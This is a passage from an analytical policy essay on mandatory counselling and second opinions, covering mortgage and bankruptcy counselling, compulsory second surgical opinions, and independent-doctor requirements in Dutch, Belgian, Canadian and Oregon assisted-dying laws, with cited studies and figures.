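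Since 2008, lenders have changed 42,634 loans so that they no longer required counselling, compared with 17,267 that still required it. Only 24 percent of the loans requiring counselling closed, compared with 55 percent of all registered loans. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) concludes that the requirement has deterred lenders from offering loans with predatory or unusual terms.

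The changed loans are good evidence that lenders respond to the trigger, but they do not show how much borrowers gained. High fees are the most common trigger, and a lender can avoid it by cutting its fees from 5.1 percent to 4.9 percent. The low closing rate is harder to interpret, because people offered unusual loans may be more likely to fail a lender's checks or find something better. The programme's official purpose is to increase borrowers' understanding, but it can hardly be doing that with only 13 sessions.

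According to IDFPR's *APLD News*, a law that took effect in January 2025 clarified that anyone exempt from the state's mortgage licence is also exempt from this programme. Since January 2026, the department's special exemption certificates for private lending have been available only for owner-occupied homes.

### Credit counselling before bankruptcy

Since October 2005, Americans have had to get credit counselling within the 180 days before they file for personal bankruptcy, except in emergencies. Congress wanted people to make an informed choice about bankruptcy, its alternatives and its consequences. Filers usually choose between Chapter 7, which sells their eligible assets and cancels eligible debts, and Chapter 13, which requires them to pay creditors for three to five years.

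*Bankruptcy Reform* (2007), an evaluation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the counselling sessions held before bankruptcy. The debtor typically pays about $50 to a non-profit agency approved by the Justice Department, and the agency must also help people who cannot pay. A session should average 60 to 90 minutes. The counsellor reviews the debtor's income, debts and spending, draws up a budget and explains the options, but may not give legal advice or recommend for or against bankruptcy. The debtor then gives the agency's certificate to the court. In the summer of 2006, only 13 percent of sessions were in person.

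Many of the agencies that would do the counselling also ran repayment plans, in which the client makes one monthly payment that the agency divides among the creditors. The creditors pay the agency a small share of what they receive, so the agency earns more if the client does not go bankrupt. In the years before the law took effect, regulators had pursued several agencies for pushing people into plans that did not help them. Congress therefore required the agencies to have independent boards and banned bonuses tied to the outcome of a session.

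These protections seem to have worked, since GAO found no sign of steering. Only about 2 or 3 percent of clients in its evidence entered a repayment plan, which also suggests that counselling rarely led people to this alternative to bankruptcy. By the time most clients called an agency, they had already seen a bankruptcy lawyer and were in serious trouble, often about to lose their homes. Agencies told GAO that many clients saw the session as an administrative obstacle.

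GAO could not establish how many people decided against bankruptcy after counselling, because nobody tracked them. In roughly the first half of 2006, agencies issued 381,005 certificates and debtors filed 263,408 bankruptcy petitions. Much of the gap of almost 118,000 has explanations other than people deciding not to file. A married couple needs two certificates for a joint petition, some people filed months after their session, and agencies reissued certificates to correct misspelt names. Joint petitions alone would account for the whole gap if they made up about 45 percent of petitions. GAO recommended tracking what happened to people after counselling, and the Justice Department agreed.

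*Prebankruptcy Credit Counseling*, a consultant's study for the department, concluded that officials first had to decide what the counselling was for, and that even then there was no accepted measure for judging agencies. A client who files for bankruptcy counts as a failure if the aim is to prevent bankruptcy, but may count as a success if the aim is an informed choice.

Later critics have mostly wanted to abolish the session. Bartell (2023) cites one author who heard from legal practitioners that the classes added needless time and cost, and another, Pamela Foohey, who called the counselling unproductive. These are opinions rather than measured outcomes, and lawyers have an interest in quick filings, but the criticisms match what counselling agencies themselves told GAO.

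People in bankruptcy must also take a money management course of about two hours before the court cancels their debts. Most of the people GAO interviewed thought this more useful than the earlier session, partly because it deals with life after bankruptcy, when people still have decisions to make. But Bartell quotes a later American Bankruptcy Institute commission, which concluded that the benefits of the course did not exceed its costs for people in Chapter 7.

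The first session has little value as a hurdle. A Chicago borrower could avoid counselling by taking a safer mortgage, but a debtor can avoid it only by not going bankrupt, which may be the worst choice available. The hurdle is also hardest on people without lawyers, who are more likely to file without a certificate. GAO warned that they could face a delay in getting court protection from creditors.

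### Reverse mortgages

A reverse mortgage lets an older homeowner borrow against the house without making monthly repayments. The debt grows until the owner dies, sells or moves out. The owner must still pay property taxes and insurance or risk losing the home. To get a federally insured reverse mortgage, a homeowner must be at least 62 and see an approved counsellor first.

Federal law requires the counsellor to be independent of the lender and of anyone selling annuities or other financial products. The session covers the cost of the loan, its effects on tax, public benefits and the owner's heirs, and alternatives such as moving house or deferring property tax. Clients usually pay the agency, sometimes out of the loan, but an agency cannot turn away someone unable to afford the fee.

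Advice comes at a better time before a mortgage than just before a bankruptcy, because a homeowner can often wait or choose something else. Counsellors must also check that the client has understood, which the Chicago pilot did not make a condition of going ahead. Under a protocol introduced in 2010, they ask ten questions about the loan and expect at least five correct answers, which is a low standard for a loan secured on someone's home. The protocol followed a 2009 undercover test by GAO, in which investigators attended 15 sessions. The information was generally accurate, but no counsellor covered every required topic.

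Some clients do not take out the loan after counselling, but the counselling is not always the reason. A few will have been comparing options from the start, and others will have failed the lender's checks or found that they had too little equity in the house.

Default rates are also hard to interpret because every borrower had to attend counselling. In 2012 nearly 10 percent of borrowers were at risk of foreclosure over unpaid taxes or insurance. The figure might have been higher without counselling, but borrowers who understood these bills could still lack the money to pay them. In 2015 the government began requiring lenders to check whether applicants could afford the bills, and to set aside part of the loan to pay them if necessary.

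### Does deterrence count as success?

Mandatory counselling can reduce risky borrowing even if borrowers learn nothing from it. Suppose a borrower values a risky loan at *v* more than a safer one, but only the risky loan requires a session, and she counts the time and trouble of attending as equivalent to *c*. If *v* is less than *c*, she will take the safer loan without ever meeting the counsellor. The lender makes a similar calculation with its $300 fee and the risk that a counsellor will report the loan.

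The hurdle's advantage over a ban is that someone with a strong reason for wanting the risky loan can still get it. Its weakness is that *v* measures how much the borrower wants the loan, not whether it is good for her. A man who wrongly believes his payments will never rise may sit through any session to get the loan, while a self-employed woman with a sound but modest reason for choosing a loan without full proof of income may give up. The hurdle works best when people have a reasonable substitute and choose the risky loan casually or because a broker recommended it.

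Many Chicago borrowers could get a safer mortgage, and for them switching was probably an improvement. The effect on people who got no mortgage is harder to judge. Some avoided a loan that would have led to them losing their home, and others may have missed a chance to buy one or to refinance more expensive debts. Agarwal and colleagues did not try to estimate the net effect.

Whether deterrence counts as success also depends on the law's purpose. Madigan wanted to stop abuse, and driving out lenders with bad records is one way to do that. But deterrence is a failure by the standard of informed choice, which Congress set for bankruptcy counselling. The same doubt applies to the collapse in British pension transfers, which happened because fewer people got full advice. It will matter more for state-scripted sessions before an abortion, because a woman put off by the extra appointment can't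 choose a milder version of the procedure instead.

If legislators only want to deter risky loans, a tax on them would be simpler than mandatory counselling and would raise some money. But counsellors can also catch differences between a borrower's loan papers and what the broker promised, which they found in 9 percent of the Chicago cases.

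## Compulsory second opinions before surgery

Surgeons usually earn more if their patients agree to an operation. In the 1970s, American unions, insurers and state governments began refusing to pay for certain operations unless the patient had first seen a second doctor. The patient was the decider, the first surgeon was an interested party, and the payer was the gatekeeper. Unlike the mortgage counsellors in Chicago, the second doctor could tell the patient plainly whether to have the operation.

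### Why payers wanted a second opinion

The first large programme began in New York in 1972. *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a 1992 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes it as a joint venture between Cornell researchers and a benefit fund run by unions and employers. Eugene McCarthy, the physician in charge, wanted to help patients make better decisions and also expected to save the fund money.

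Much of the early history comes from *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), the record of a hearing by the Senate Special Committee on Aging. Operations per head in the United States rose by 93 percent between 1971 and 1982. Surgeons performed hysterectomies 80 percent more often in the South than in the Northeast, and hernia repair rates varied by as much as 380 percent between parts of Massachusetts. The committee's staff blamed much of this variation on local habit and individual doctors' preferences.

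In 1976 a House subcommittee concluded that surgeons had performed about 2 million unnecessary operations in 1974, at a cost of $4 billion. It recommended compulsory second opinions in Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and Medicaid, which the states run for people on low incomes. The same year, Massachusetts passed a law requiring them in its Medicaid programme. McCarthy estimated that 15 to 20 million Americans had a health plan with such a requirement by 1985.

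### How a programme worked

Owens-Illinois, a manufacturer in Toledo, Ohio, introduced a typical programme in 1983. It covered 13 non-emergency procedures, including hysterectomy, back surgery and cataract removal. An employee whose doctor recommended one of these called a nurse, who offered a list of specialists. The specialists had to agree not to perform the operation themselves. The nurse could waive the second opinion if no suitable specialist was nearby. Employees who skipped the second opinion paid 20 percent of the cost of surgery, but those who got one kept their full cover whatever the specialist advised.

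Compulsion also gave patients an excuse to ask for a second opinion. Larry Penberthy, a Seattle engineer, told the senators how hard it had been to defy a cardiologist who wanted him to have heart bypass surgery within ten days. McCarthy said that at least half of the patients in compulsory programmes asked the organisers not to tell their own doctor. Senator Quentin Burdick, who had seen the same doctor for 20 years, thought a legal requirement would be easier for both doctor and patient. This is a good argument for compulsion, because some people want another opinion but fear that asking will seem disloyal.

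### When the second doctor disagreed

Patients could usually have the operation even if the second doctor opposed it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a companion report on the 14 states with such programmes in 1990, found that nine paid for surgery regardless, while the other five paid only if the second doctor agreed. In those five states, the second doctor had a veto over surgery for patients who could not afford it themselves, as a doctor who assesses eligibility for an assisted death does.

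Massachusetts sent patients to a third doctor if the first two disagreed. Ten states paid nothing towards an operation if the patient had not obtained the required second opinion. Pennsylvania paid half, and the other three paid the hospital but not the surgeon, which gave surgeons a strong reason to make sure their patients complied.

Eight states reported a *non-confirmation rate*, the share of second opinions that disagree with the first recommendation. The rates ranged from 0.6 percent in Oregon to 10.6 percent in Michigan and were lowest in states where a disagreement blocked payment. Doctors there may have been reluctant to veto a colleague's operation, or surgeons may have proposed only operations they were sure a second doctor would approve. Oregon's rate may also have been low because its programme covered every elective inpatient operation, including many that few doctors would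 dispute.

### Disagreement, refusal and deterrence

Patients can ignore a second opinion, so a high non-confirmation rate does not by itself mean that fewer people have surgery. McCarthy told the Senate committee that his group had studied more than 50,000 second opinions over 14 years. In compulsory programmes, 14 to 18 percent did not confirm the need for surgery. His team followed these patients for up to five years and found that between two-thirds and almost 80 percent never had the operation. Roughly 9 to 14 percent of the operations reviewed were therefore cancelled after the second opinion disagreed with the first.

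A programme can also reduce surgery before anyone gives a second opinion, because a surgeon who expects a colleague to check his recommendation may not propose a doubtful operation. Researchers call this the *sentinel effect*. Similarly, some Chicago lenders stopped offering loans that a counsellor would have to review.

Suppose surgeons would normally recommend 1,000 operations but recommend only 900 because they expect a review. Second doctors oppose 15 percent of these, or 135, and two-thirds of the patients in those cases decide against surgery. That removes another 90 operations and leaves 810, a fall of 19 percent. More than half of the fall comes from the 100 operations that surgeons never recommended.

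McCarthy attributed a drop of 10 to 18 percent in surgical claims to the sentinel effect. But that drop includes operations that patients declined after the doctors disagreed, and by his own figures these could account for most of it. His example from Saskatchewan is better evidence of deterrence. Hysterectomies there fell by more than half after a medical committee began monitoring surgeons' reasons for performing them.

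The main study of a compulsory state programme was the 1981–82 evaluation of Massachusetts Medicaid by Abt Associates, a research firm working for the federal government. It estimated that the requirement had cut the volume of surgery by 20 percent and saved about $1 million a year. A later draft estimated the reduction at between 9 and 30 percent and reported no appreciable effect on patients' health in uncomplicated cases.

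Disagreements alone probably can't explain a 20 percent fall. In 1990 the state's non-confirmation rate was below Michigan's 10.6 percent, and about half of the patients without confirmation had surgery anyway. At those rates, disagreements would have prevented at most about 5 percent of operations. Disagreements may have been more common in the programme's early years, but much of the fall probably came from surgeons recommending fewer operations, or from changes unrelated to the programme.

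### Who is right when two surgeons disagree

A disagreement between two surgeons does not always mean that an unnecessary operation was caught in time. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people with knee pain see a surgeon, and an operation would help 500 of them. This surgeon and the one giving the second opinion each judge 90 percent of patients correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

The first surgeon recommends the operation to 500 people, of whom 450 need it and 50 do not. The second surgeon sees all 500 and advises 90 against it, including 45 who need it. The non-confirmation rate is 18 percent, the top of McCarthy's range, but the first surgeon was right in half of the disagreements.

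The second surgeon's objections are wrong more often if more people need the operation. If it would help 800 of the 1,000, the first surgeon recommends it to 740 people, and the second disagrees about 90 of them and is wrong about 72 of those. He is as skilled as before, but nearly everyone he now sees needs surgery, so most of his objections are mistakes.

The programmes also checked only recommendations to operate. In the first example, the first surgeon wrongly sends away 50 people who need the operation, and no second doctor sees them. A check that applies only to people advised to have surgery will reduce the number of operations even if surgeons are performing too few.

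A low non-confirmation rate is not proof of good surgery either, because doctors with the same training can share the same mistakes. Penberthy warned the senators about second opinions from a doctor's working partner. He said that five of the six doctors he had consulted had overlooked the healthy side arteries carrying blood around his blockages.

For many operations there may be no single right answer, since patients differ in how they weigh pain against the risks of surgery. The Senate committee's staff recognised this and argued that patients should ultimately decide what was necessary. But they treated the fall in operations under compulsory programmes as the best measure of unnecessary surgery. This was inconsistent, because the fall included operations that surgeons had never offered and patients had no chance to reject.

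Using such reductions, the staff estimated that Medicare could save between $0.7 billion and $1.2 billion a year on nine types of surgery. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, estimated that the chairman's proposal would save Medicare $80 million a year once it was fully in effect.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The federal government tried voluntary second opinions first. From 1978 it ran a telephone hotline and publicity campaign, along with three-year trials for Medicare patients in New York and Detroit. Fewer than 3 percent of eligible patients took part in the trials. Abt concluded that only compulsory programmes could save money, since surgeons had little reason to expect a review if almost nobody asked for one.

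An internal federal analysis from 1982 nevertheless calculated that voluntary second opinions saved about $16 for every dollar spent. It used insurance records from three states and counted an operation as avoided if the patient had not had surgery within six months. But the analysis acknowledged that people who ask for a second opinion may already be reluctant to have surgery, and it left out the cost of other treatment. Medicare recorded only 1,636 second opinions in a year with about 11.5 million surgical procedures, so even a very high return on each one would have made little difference to its total spending.

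Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed research on second-opinion programmes and found at least one serious weakness in every study. Some lacked an appropriate control group, so they could not show what would have happened without a second opinion. Others measured costs and outcomes too narrowly, or were too short or small to detect changes in how a general population used medical care. They concluded that the programmes' value was still an open question. Their review grew out of *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Barton and Newhouse 1989), a background paper for a government report to Congress.

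These criticisms seem justified. McCarthy found that a compulsory programme returned $2.63 for every dollar spent, but this figure depends on what counts as a benefit, since a third of the gain came from employees' productivity and not from lower medical bills. At Owens-Illinois, patients avoided surgery in 97 of the 459 cases reviewed in 1983, but in 22 of those 97 the second doctor had also recommended it. Some patients change their minds even when both doctors recommend surgery, so a study needs a comparison group to show how many would have done so without the programme.

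A later trial of caesarean sections had a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned groups to follow clinical guidelines and obtain a mandatory second opinion, and compared them with groups that did not. The caesarean rate fell by 1.9 percentage points more in the assigned groups than in the comparison groups. The effect was real but small, and the guidelines may have caused part of it.

### Why the mandates faded

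At the 1985 hearing, Medicare's managers opposed a compulsory programme. James Scott, their representative, said new medical review organisations would prevent unnecessary surgery just as well. The chairman, Senator John Heinz, asked whether a programme that only broke even would be worth having because it left patients better informed. Scott accepted that second opinions had some value in educating patients, but saw no additional advantage in making them compulsory. He also noted that a patient in Smith Center, Kansas, would have to travel 75 miles for a second opinion. Heinz replied that his proposal allowed waivers for hardship.

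In 1986 the same agency proposed requiring second opinions for ten common operations in every state Medicaid programme, unless a state had an equally effective alternative. It tentatively abandoned the plan in 1990. The HHS Office of Inspector General had pressed for compulsory programmes since 1983, but it supported dropping the plan because recent evidence was thin and inconsistent. A 1981 evaluation found that Wisconsin's programme saved money, but by 1985 it was only breaking even. By the early 1990s, second opinions there saved more than they cost for only one of the two procedures reviewed.

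Michigan ended its programme in October 1990. Half of the patients whose second doctor advised against surgery were having it anyway, and a separate hospital review had found that only about 3 percent of operations were medically unnecessary. State officials also thought that doctors had become used to others checking their work. Private insurers had stopped selling second opinions as a stand-alone product because second doctors now usually agreed with the first.

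If a second-opinion programme deters surgeons from proposing doubtful operations, its reviewers will eventually find little to object to, and the programme may then look like a waste of money. When the non-confirmation rate (the share of proposed operations that reviewers did not endorse) fell, insurers could not tell whether surgeons had permanently changed their habits or would return to their old ones once the reviews stopped.

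Most states chose *precertification* instead, in which the surgeon or hospital asks a reviewer to approve the operation beforehand. This is more convenient because the patient doesn't have to see another doctor, and it can also deter surgeons from recommending unnecessary surgery. But it gives the patient no independent advice, and the reviewer can refuse payment for an operation the patient wants.

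Some compulsory programmes survived. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, including McCarthy, 1997) followed up a union programme in New York. Of 5,601 second opinions in 1993 and 1994, 490 did not confirm the need for surgery. According to insurance claims, 62 percent of these patients had no operation over the next two years. The estimated return had fallen to $1.34 for every dollar spent.

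| Programme | Second opinions against surgery | Of those, patients who had no operation | Operations avoided after a disagreement, as a share of all second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's compulsory programmes, to 1985 | 14–18% | Two-thirds to almost 80% | 9–14% |
| Owens-Illinois, 1983 | 19% | About 86% | 16% |
| Michigan Medicaid, about 1990 | 10.6% | About half | 5% |
| New York union, 1993–94 | 9% | 62% | 5% |

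The last column is an upper limit on the effect of the second opinions, because some patients would have changed their minds without one. It excludes operations that surgeons never proposed.

### Second opinions by choice

*Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions*, a study of Israeli doctors, reports that second opinions have since become more of a patient's right than a condition of payment, and cites surveys in which 16 to 42 percent of patients sought one. Patients who choose a second opinion are likely to have more doubtful cases, or more doubts about their doctor, than those required to get one. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a voluntary programme for car workers in Michigan had a non-confirmation rate of 30 percent, about twice the rate in McCarthy's compulsory programmes.

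The choice of doctor matters too. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard cardiologist, described 100 patients to the Senate committee. They had come to his group after other doctors recommended heart bypass surgery, and most had referred themselves. His group advised 85 of them to continue with medical treatment, and nine of those had surgery anyway. Only one of the patients who avoided surgery died over an average of 18 months, which suggests that waiting was reasonably safe for these stable patients. But his group had already published research favouring medical treatment for such patients, so people who were reluctant to have surgery had good reason to choose his group.

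*Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) examined a much larger American service, run by the private company Best Doctors, which offered free second opinions to employees of its client firms. The company's doctors collected each patient's full medical records and sent them to a specialist, along with the main unanswered questions. In 2011 and 2012 the specialists changed the diagnosis or treatment for more than 40 percent of participants. The changes had a moderate or major clinical impact on diagnosis in about 21 percent of cases and on treatment in nearly 31 percent.

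The study could not establish how often the second opinions were correct or whether patients did better as a result. About 95 percent of participants were satisfied, but only 61 percent planned to follow the specialist's advice, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the advice changed what people did. Some may have valued a second opinion because it helped them understand the first.

German law gives patients a right to a second opinion before elective surgery and sets quality standards that doctors must meet for public health insurers to pay. Because patients can decline the second opinion, the law doesn't force an extra appointment on people who are content with their surgeon, but it does less to help those who are afraid to question theirs. *Analysis of second opinion programs*, a survey of German insurers, cites an earlier population survey in which 24 percent of respondents had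 obtained at least one second opinion. In *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients’ decision*, a study of a Bavarian programme for people advised to have a knee replacement, Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues (2021) noted that the effects of second opinions before elective surgery were still largely unknown.

Back and neck surgery is a useful test of second opinions because surgeons often disagree about it. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of the research, found that first and second doctors agreed on the need for an operation in 0 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the study. In one study, 44 percent of patients who sought a second opinion themselves had surgery within a year, compared with 75 percent of patients who did not get one. Those who sought one may have been less willing to have surgery from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

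Two studies in the review looked at insurers' second-opinion services. After one service began, spinal operations fell by 29 percent, from 2.7 to 1.9 per 1,000 members. Under the other, they rose by 9 percent between 2008 and 2013. Surgery rates change for many reasons, so neither figure is strong evidence about second opinions.

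## Second doctors in assisted dying laws

In some places, a second doctor's unfavourable opinion stops a request for an assisted death, whereas patients in most American second-opinion programmes could ignore the second surgeon. The second surgeon advised the patient, but a Dutch or Belgian consultant advises the first doctor, who decides whether to proceed.

Assisted dying includes euthanasia, in which a doctor administers the lethal drug, and assisted suicide, in which the patient takes it themselves. The Netherlands and Canada allow both, almost all assisted deaths in Belgium are by euthanasia, and Oregon allows only assisted suicide.

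### Who chooses the second doctor

*The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Dutch conditions. The attending doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also have informed the patient about their condition and prognosis, and concluded with them that there is no reasonable alternative. An independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion on all these points.

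Belgium's 2002 Act is similar, according to *Nationwide survey to evaluate the decision-making process in euthanasia requests in Belgium* (Cohen, Van Wesemael and colleagues, 2014). If the doctors do not expect the patient to die soon, a third doctor, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the disease, must also assess the request.

Canada requires two independent assessments, each by a doctor or nurse practitioner. *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* (Buiting, van Delden and colleagues, 2009) described Oregon's law as requiring both the attending doctor and a consultant to confirm that the patient has a terminal illness and is capable of deciding. If either believes that a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, they must refer the patient to a psychiatrist or psychologist.

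| | Who chooses the second doctor | What independence means | Does the second doctor know the first one's view? | Does a negative opinion block the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The attending doctor, usually through a network that assigns someone | Not a colleague, not treating the patient, and a stranger to the patient | Yes | No, but the attending doctor must justify going ahead |
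| Belgium | The attending doctor, sometimes through a network | No family or hierarchical tie between the doctors, and not treating the patient | Usually | The Act does not say, but for minors it does |
| Canada | A regional programme or the first assessor | No supervision, financial interest or other tie that would affect objectivity | Depends on the region | Yes, though a third assessor may be available |
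| Oregon | The attending doctor | The Act does not define it | Yes | Yes, because both doctors must confirm |

The Belgian entries come from several sources because the Act leaves a lot unspecified. *What Domains of Belgian Euthanasia Practice are Governed* (Archer, Willmott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the national control commission defined independence. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that both consultants must agree before a minor can have euthanasia. For psychiatric patients, the Flemish Psychiatric Association asks for favourable opinions from at least two psychiatrists, which is stricter than the Act.

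Canadian regions differ on whether the second assessor should know what the first one concluded. Stafinski, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptions and Experiences with Medical Assistance in Dying Models Across Canada*, found that some do not let the two assessors talk to each other, and some keep the first assessment out of the patient's electronic record. Others let them talk as long as the second assessor makes their own decision. Keeping the first opinion hidden stops the second assessor from deferring to it, but also means they cannot ask a doctor who has known the patient for years whether the request is in character.

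### The Dutch and Belgian networks

Most doctors receive few requests for euthanasia, and the nearest colleague may be no more experienced. The Royal Dutch Medical Association and the country's association of general practitioners therefore set up Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands (SCEN), which began in Amsterdam in 1997 and went national in 1999. *Establishing specialized health services for professional consultation in euthanasia* (Van Wesemael, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) compared SCEN with its Belgian counterpart, the Life End Information Forum (LEIF). The advocacy group Right to Die with Dignity and professionals with experience in palliative care founded LEIF in 2003.

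A doctor who needs a SCEN consultant calls a district number, and the service assigns one. Consultants need five years' experience as a doctor and take a course of about 23 hours, including practice conversations with actors. In 2009 the patient's health insurer paid them a standard €280 after they filed their report. Unlike most of the British steelworkers' pension advisers, they had no financial reason to prefer one answer over another.

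LEIF offered a similar amount of training but no standard fee, and its direct government grant had ended. Doctors could call its central number or choose a LEIF consultant and contact them directly. Van Wesemael and colleagues thought this informality might make the service more approachable, but it also lets the attending doctor pick someone likely to agree.

Both networks exclude doctors who oppose euthanasia in principle, on the ground that such doctors could not judge a request objectively. Their selection criteria do not exclude doctors who are strongly in favour of it.

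SCEN doctors carried out 78 percent of Dutch consultations in 2015, according to Bergman, Pasman and Onwuteaka-Philipsen (2020), in *Complexities in consultations in case of euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide*. SCEN doctors surveyed in 2016 and 2017 described 938 recent consultations and rated 21.6 percent of them as difficult. In about 23 percent of cases, the attending doctor had already promised to grant the request before the consultation, and in another 46 percent the doctor had decided to grant it.

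The consultation can still matter at that stage, because a doctor who expects a written report from a stranger has a reason to prepare the case properly. But a consultant who disagrees may be asking a colleague to break a promise to a dying patient. When 449 SCEN doctors described their most difficult consultation of 2015, 8.9 percent mentioned pressure from the attending doctor or a failure to understand their doubts or judgment. Another 5.6 percent mentioned relatives putting pressure on the doctor.

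Even with a national network, it was sometimes unclear how independent a consultant was. Buiting and colleagues studied 158 Dutch files from 2005, of which 85 percent involved a doctor from the network, SCEN. The attending doctor described the consultant as a known colleague in 21 percent of the files and did not make the relationship clear in 24 percent. Review committees had asked for more information in 75 of the cases, and 19 percent of those queries concerned the consultant's independence. The committees eventually approved all 158.

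### Independence in Belgium

In 2009, Cohen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,006 Belgian doctors in specialties likely to care for dying patients, and 34 percent of those eligible replied. The analysis covers 244 Dutch-speaking doctors in Flanders and Brussels, who each described the most recent euthanasia request they had received.

Seventy percent of the doctors had consulted a second doctor about the request. Some of the others had already decided to refuse and saw no need for another opinion. Of the 123 cases that ended in euthanasia, 92 percent had included a consultation, which leaves about ten deaths without the second opinion that the law requires.

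The survey measured the consultations against a Dutch protocol, and independence was the requirement that they most often failed.

| | LEIF consultants (51) | Other consultants (119) |
|---|---|---|
| Not a colleague of the attending doctor | 69% | 30% |
| Not also treating the patient | 89% | 54% |
| Did not know the patient | 86% | 49% |
| Spoke to or examined the patient | 96% | 93% |
| Wrote a report | 73% | 67% |
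| Concluded that the conditions were met | 90% | 76% |

Some of these consultants may have met the Belgian test for independence, since colleagues of equal rank have no hierarchical tie. But about a third of all the consultants were also treating the patient, which fails the Belgian test too.

LEIF consultants were more independent than the others, yet they approved more requests. Attending doctors may have turned to LEIF when they already intended to go ahead. LEIF doctors may also have better understood which requests the law allows, or may already have been more sympathetic to euthanasia. The survey does not show which of these explanations is correct. LEIF consultants also helped to perform the euthanasia in 44 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the others. An inexperienced doctor may welcome the help, but it means the consultant takes part in the act they were supposed to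 check.

About 38 percent of attending doctors said the second opinion had played little or no part in their decision. All these figures come from the doctors' memories of requests that were sometimes years old.

### When doctors overrule the second opinion

A Dutch doctor may perform euthanasia even if the second doctor's opinion is unfavourable, but must report the death to a regional review committee, as in every other case. If the committee finds that the doctor broke the rules, it must inform the prosecution service and the health inspectorate.

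Bosma and colleagues examined how the committees handled cases in which the patient's suffering came from a psychiatric disorder. The committees expect extra caution in these cases, including an assessment by an independent psychiatrist. Doctors reported 536 such deaths between 2017 and 2022, and the study covers 72 that the committees published. The committees faulted 11 of the 72. Because they publish every case they fault, this is about 2 percent of all 536, although Bosma and colleagues give 1.3 percent.

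All 11 failures involved the independent opinion. In seven cases, no independent psychiatrist had assessed the patient. In an eighth, two psychiatrists had, but neither checked whether the patient was properly informed. The attending doctor thought a further consultation would be a burdensome formality.

In the other three cases, an attending psychiatrist went ahead despite a negative opinion:

- In one 2018 case, two psychiatrists had doubts. The first wrote a very short report, and the second argued clearly that there might still be ways to relieve the patient's suffering. The attending doctor did not ask for another opinion, partly to avoid the impression of "shopping around". The committee replied that the doctor should certainly have done so, as a protection against tunnel vision.
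- In another 2018 case, a psychiatrist recommended a treatment with a small chance of success. The patient went to one interview and could not face more. A second consultant, who was not a psychiatrist, advised getting further psychiatric advice, but the attending doctor did not get it.
- In 2022 a psychiatrist found that the patient was not competent to make the request. A second consultant, who was not a psychiatrist, thought that all the conditions were met. The attending doctor called this a difference in interpretation, and the committee found the doctor insufficiently open to other views.

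The committees criticised doctors for failing to engage with a reasoned objection, but did not treat seeking a further opinion as suspicious in itself. The 2022 case suggests that a favourable opinion does not cancel an unfavourable one from someone better qualified. This approach seems right, but the committees could apply it only after the patients had died.

Three cases do not show how often doctors overrule a consultant, because the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees publish only some of the cases they approve. The committees have also changed their guidance since then, publishing a new edition of their *EuthanasiaCode* in January 2026.

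### Assessor shopping in Canada

Assessor shopping means approaching further assessors until one approves the request. The most direct evidence comes from *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7* (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 50 Canadian nurses and nurse practitioners in 2020 and 2021. One interviewee said that a "very resourceful, smart person" could find an assessor who would approve them. Some patients who had been refused sought a third assessment and were approved.

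Staff sometimes helped patients qualify. One coordinator, who matched patients with assessors, described asking clinicians beforehand whether they expected to find the patient eligible, so that patients would not meet someone who was going to say no. In another case, an assessor told a man with a chronic condition that he was not eligible but would become so if he refused antibiotics and preventive care. He had a right to refuse treatment, but the advice came from one of the people deciding whether he qualified.

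The interviews suggest that the reason for this is emotional and has little to do with ideology. Assessors felt guilty and sad about refusing people, and some found difficult assessments more draining than the deaths themselves. Reviewers who find refusals painful will tend to look for ways to approve requests.

Most of the interviewees supported assisted dying and worked where it was relatively common, so the study shows that these practices occurred, but not how often. Their support makes their accounts more credible on this point, since they had no obvious reason to make the safeguards look weak.

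There is a good case for letting patients try again, because assessors can be stricter than the law and the law itself can be vague. In 113 interviews covering every province and territory except Nunavut, Stafinski and colleagues found that the timeframes used for a "reasonably foreseeable" death ranged from days or weeks to five or ten years. Patients whose death was not foreseeable were ineligible until the law changed in 2021. They can now qualify, but must normally wait at least 90 days from the start of the first assessment. Pesut and colleagues also heard of doctors who were not assessors and did not realise that they lacked the authority to rule a patient out.

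Patients may also change doctors for reasons unrelated to eligibility. Many doctors will not perform euthanasia for reasons of conscience, and 64 percent of Dutch doctors cannot imagine ever doing so for a psychiatric patient. Patients they turn away can go to the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, a specialist service. It granted only 10 percent of the psychiatric requests it received between 2017 and 2022, so a new doctor may also refuse.

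Opponents of allowing further assessments after a refusal argue that requiring two approvals means little if a refusal never counts. Each additional assessor gives an ineligible patient another chance of a mistaken approval. They also argue that it is unfair for patients with the same condition to get different answers because some are well informed and persistent enough to get a third opinion while others accept the first refusal.

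Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different practices. Under the procedure in most Canadian jurisdictions, two assessors who disagree discuss the case, and a third assesses the patient if they still disagree. This can correct an over-strict assessor without hiding the refusal. Vetting assessors beforehand is much harder to defend. A coordinator may reasonably check that clinicians understand the law, but a coordinator who asks how they are likely to decide can exclude sceptical assessors before they have met the patient.

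Many assessors rely on the Canadian Association of MAiD Assessors and Providers for guidance about foreseeable death. The association represents clinicians who do this work, so it is not a neutral authority on how strict they should be. Both Canadian studies recruited some of their interviewees through the association.

### What official figures leave out

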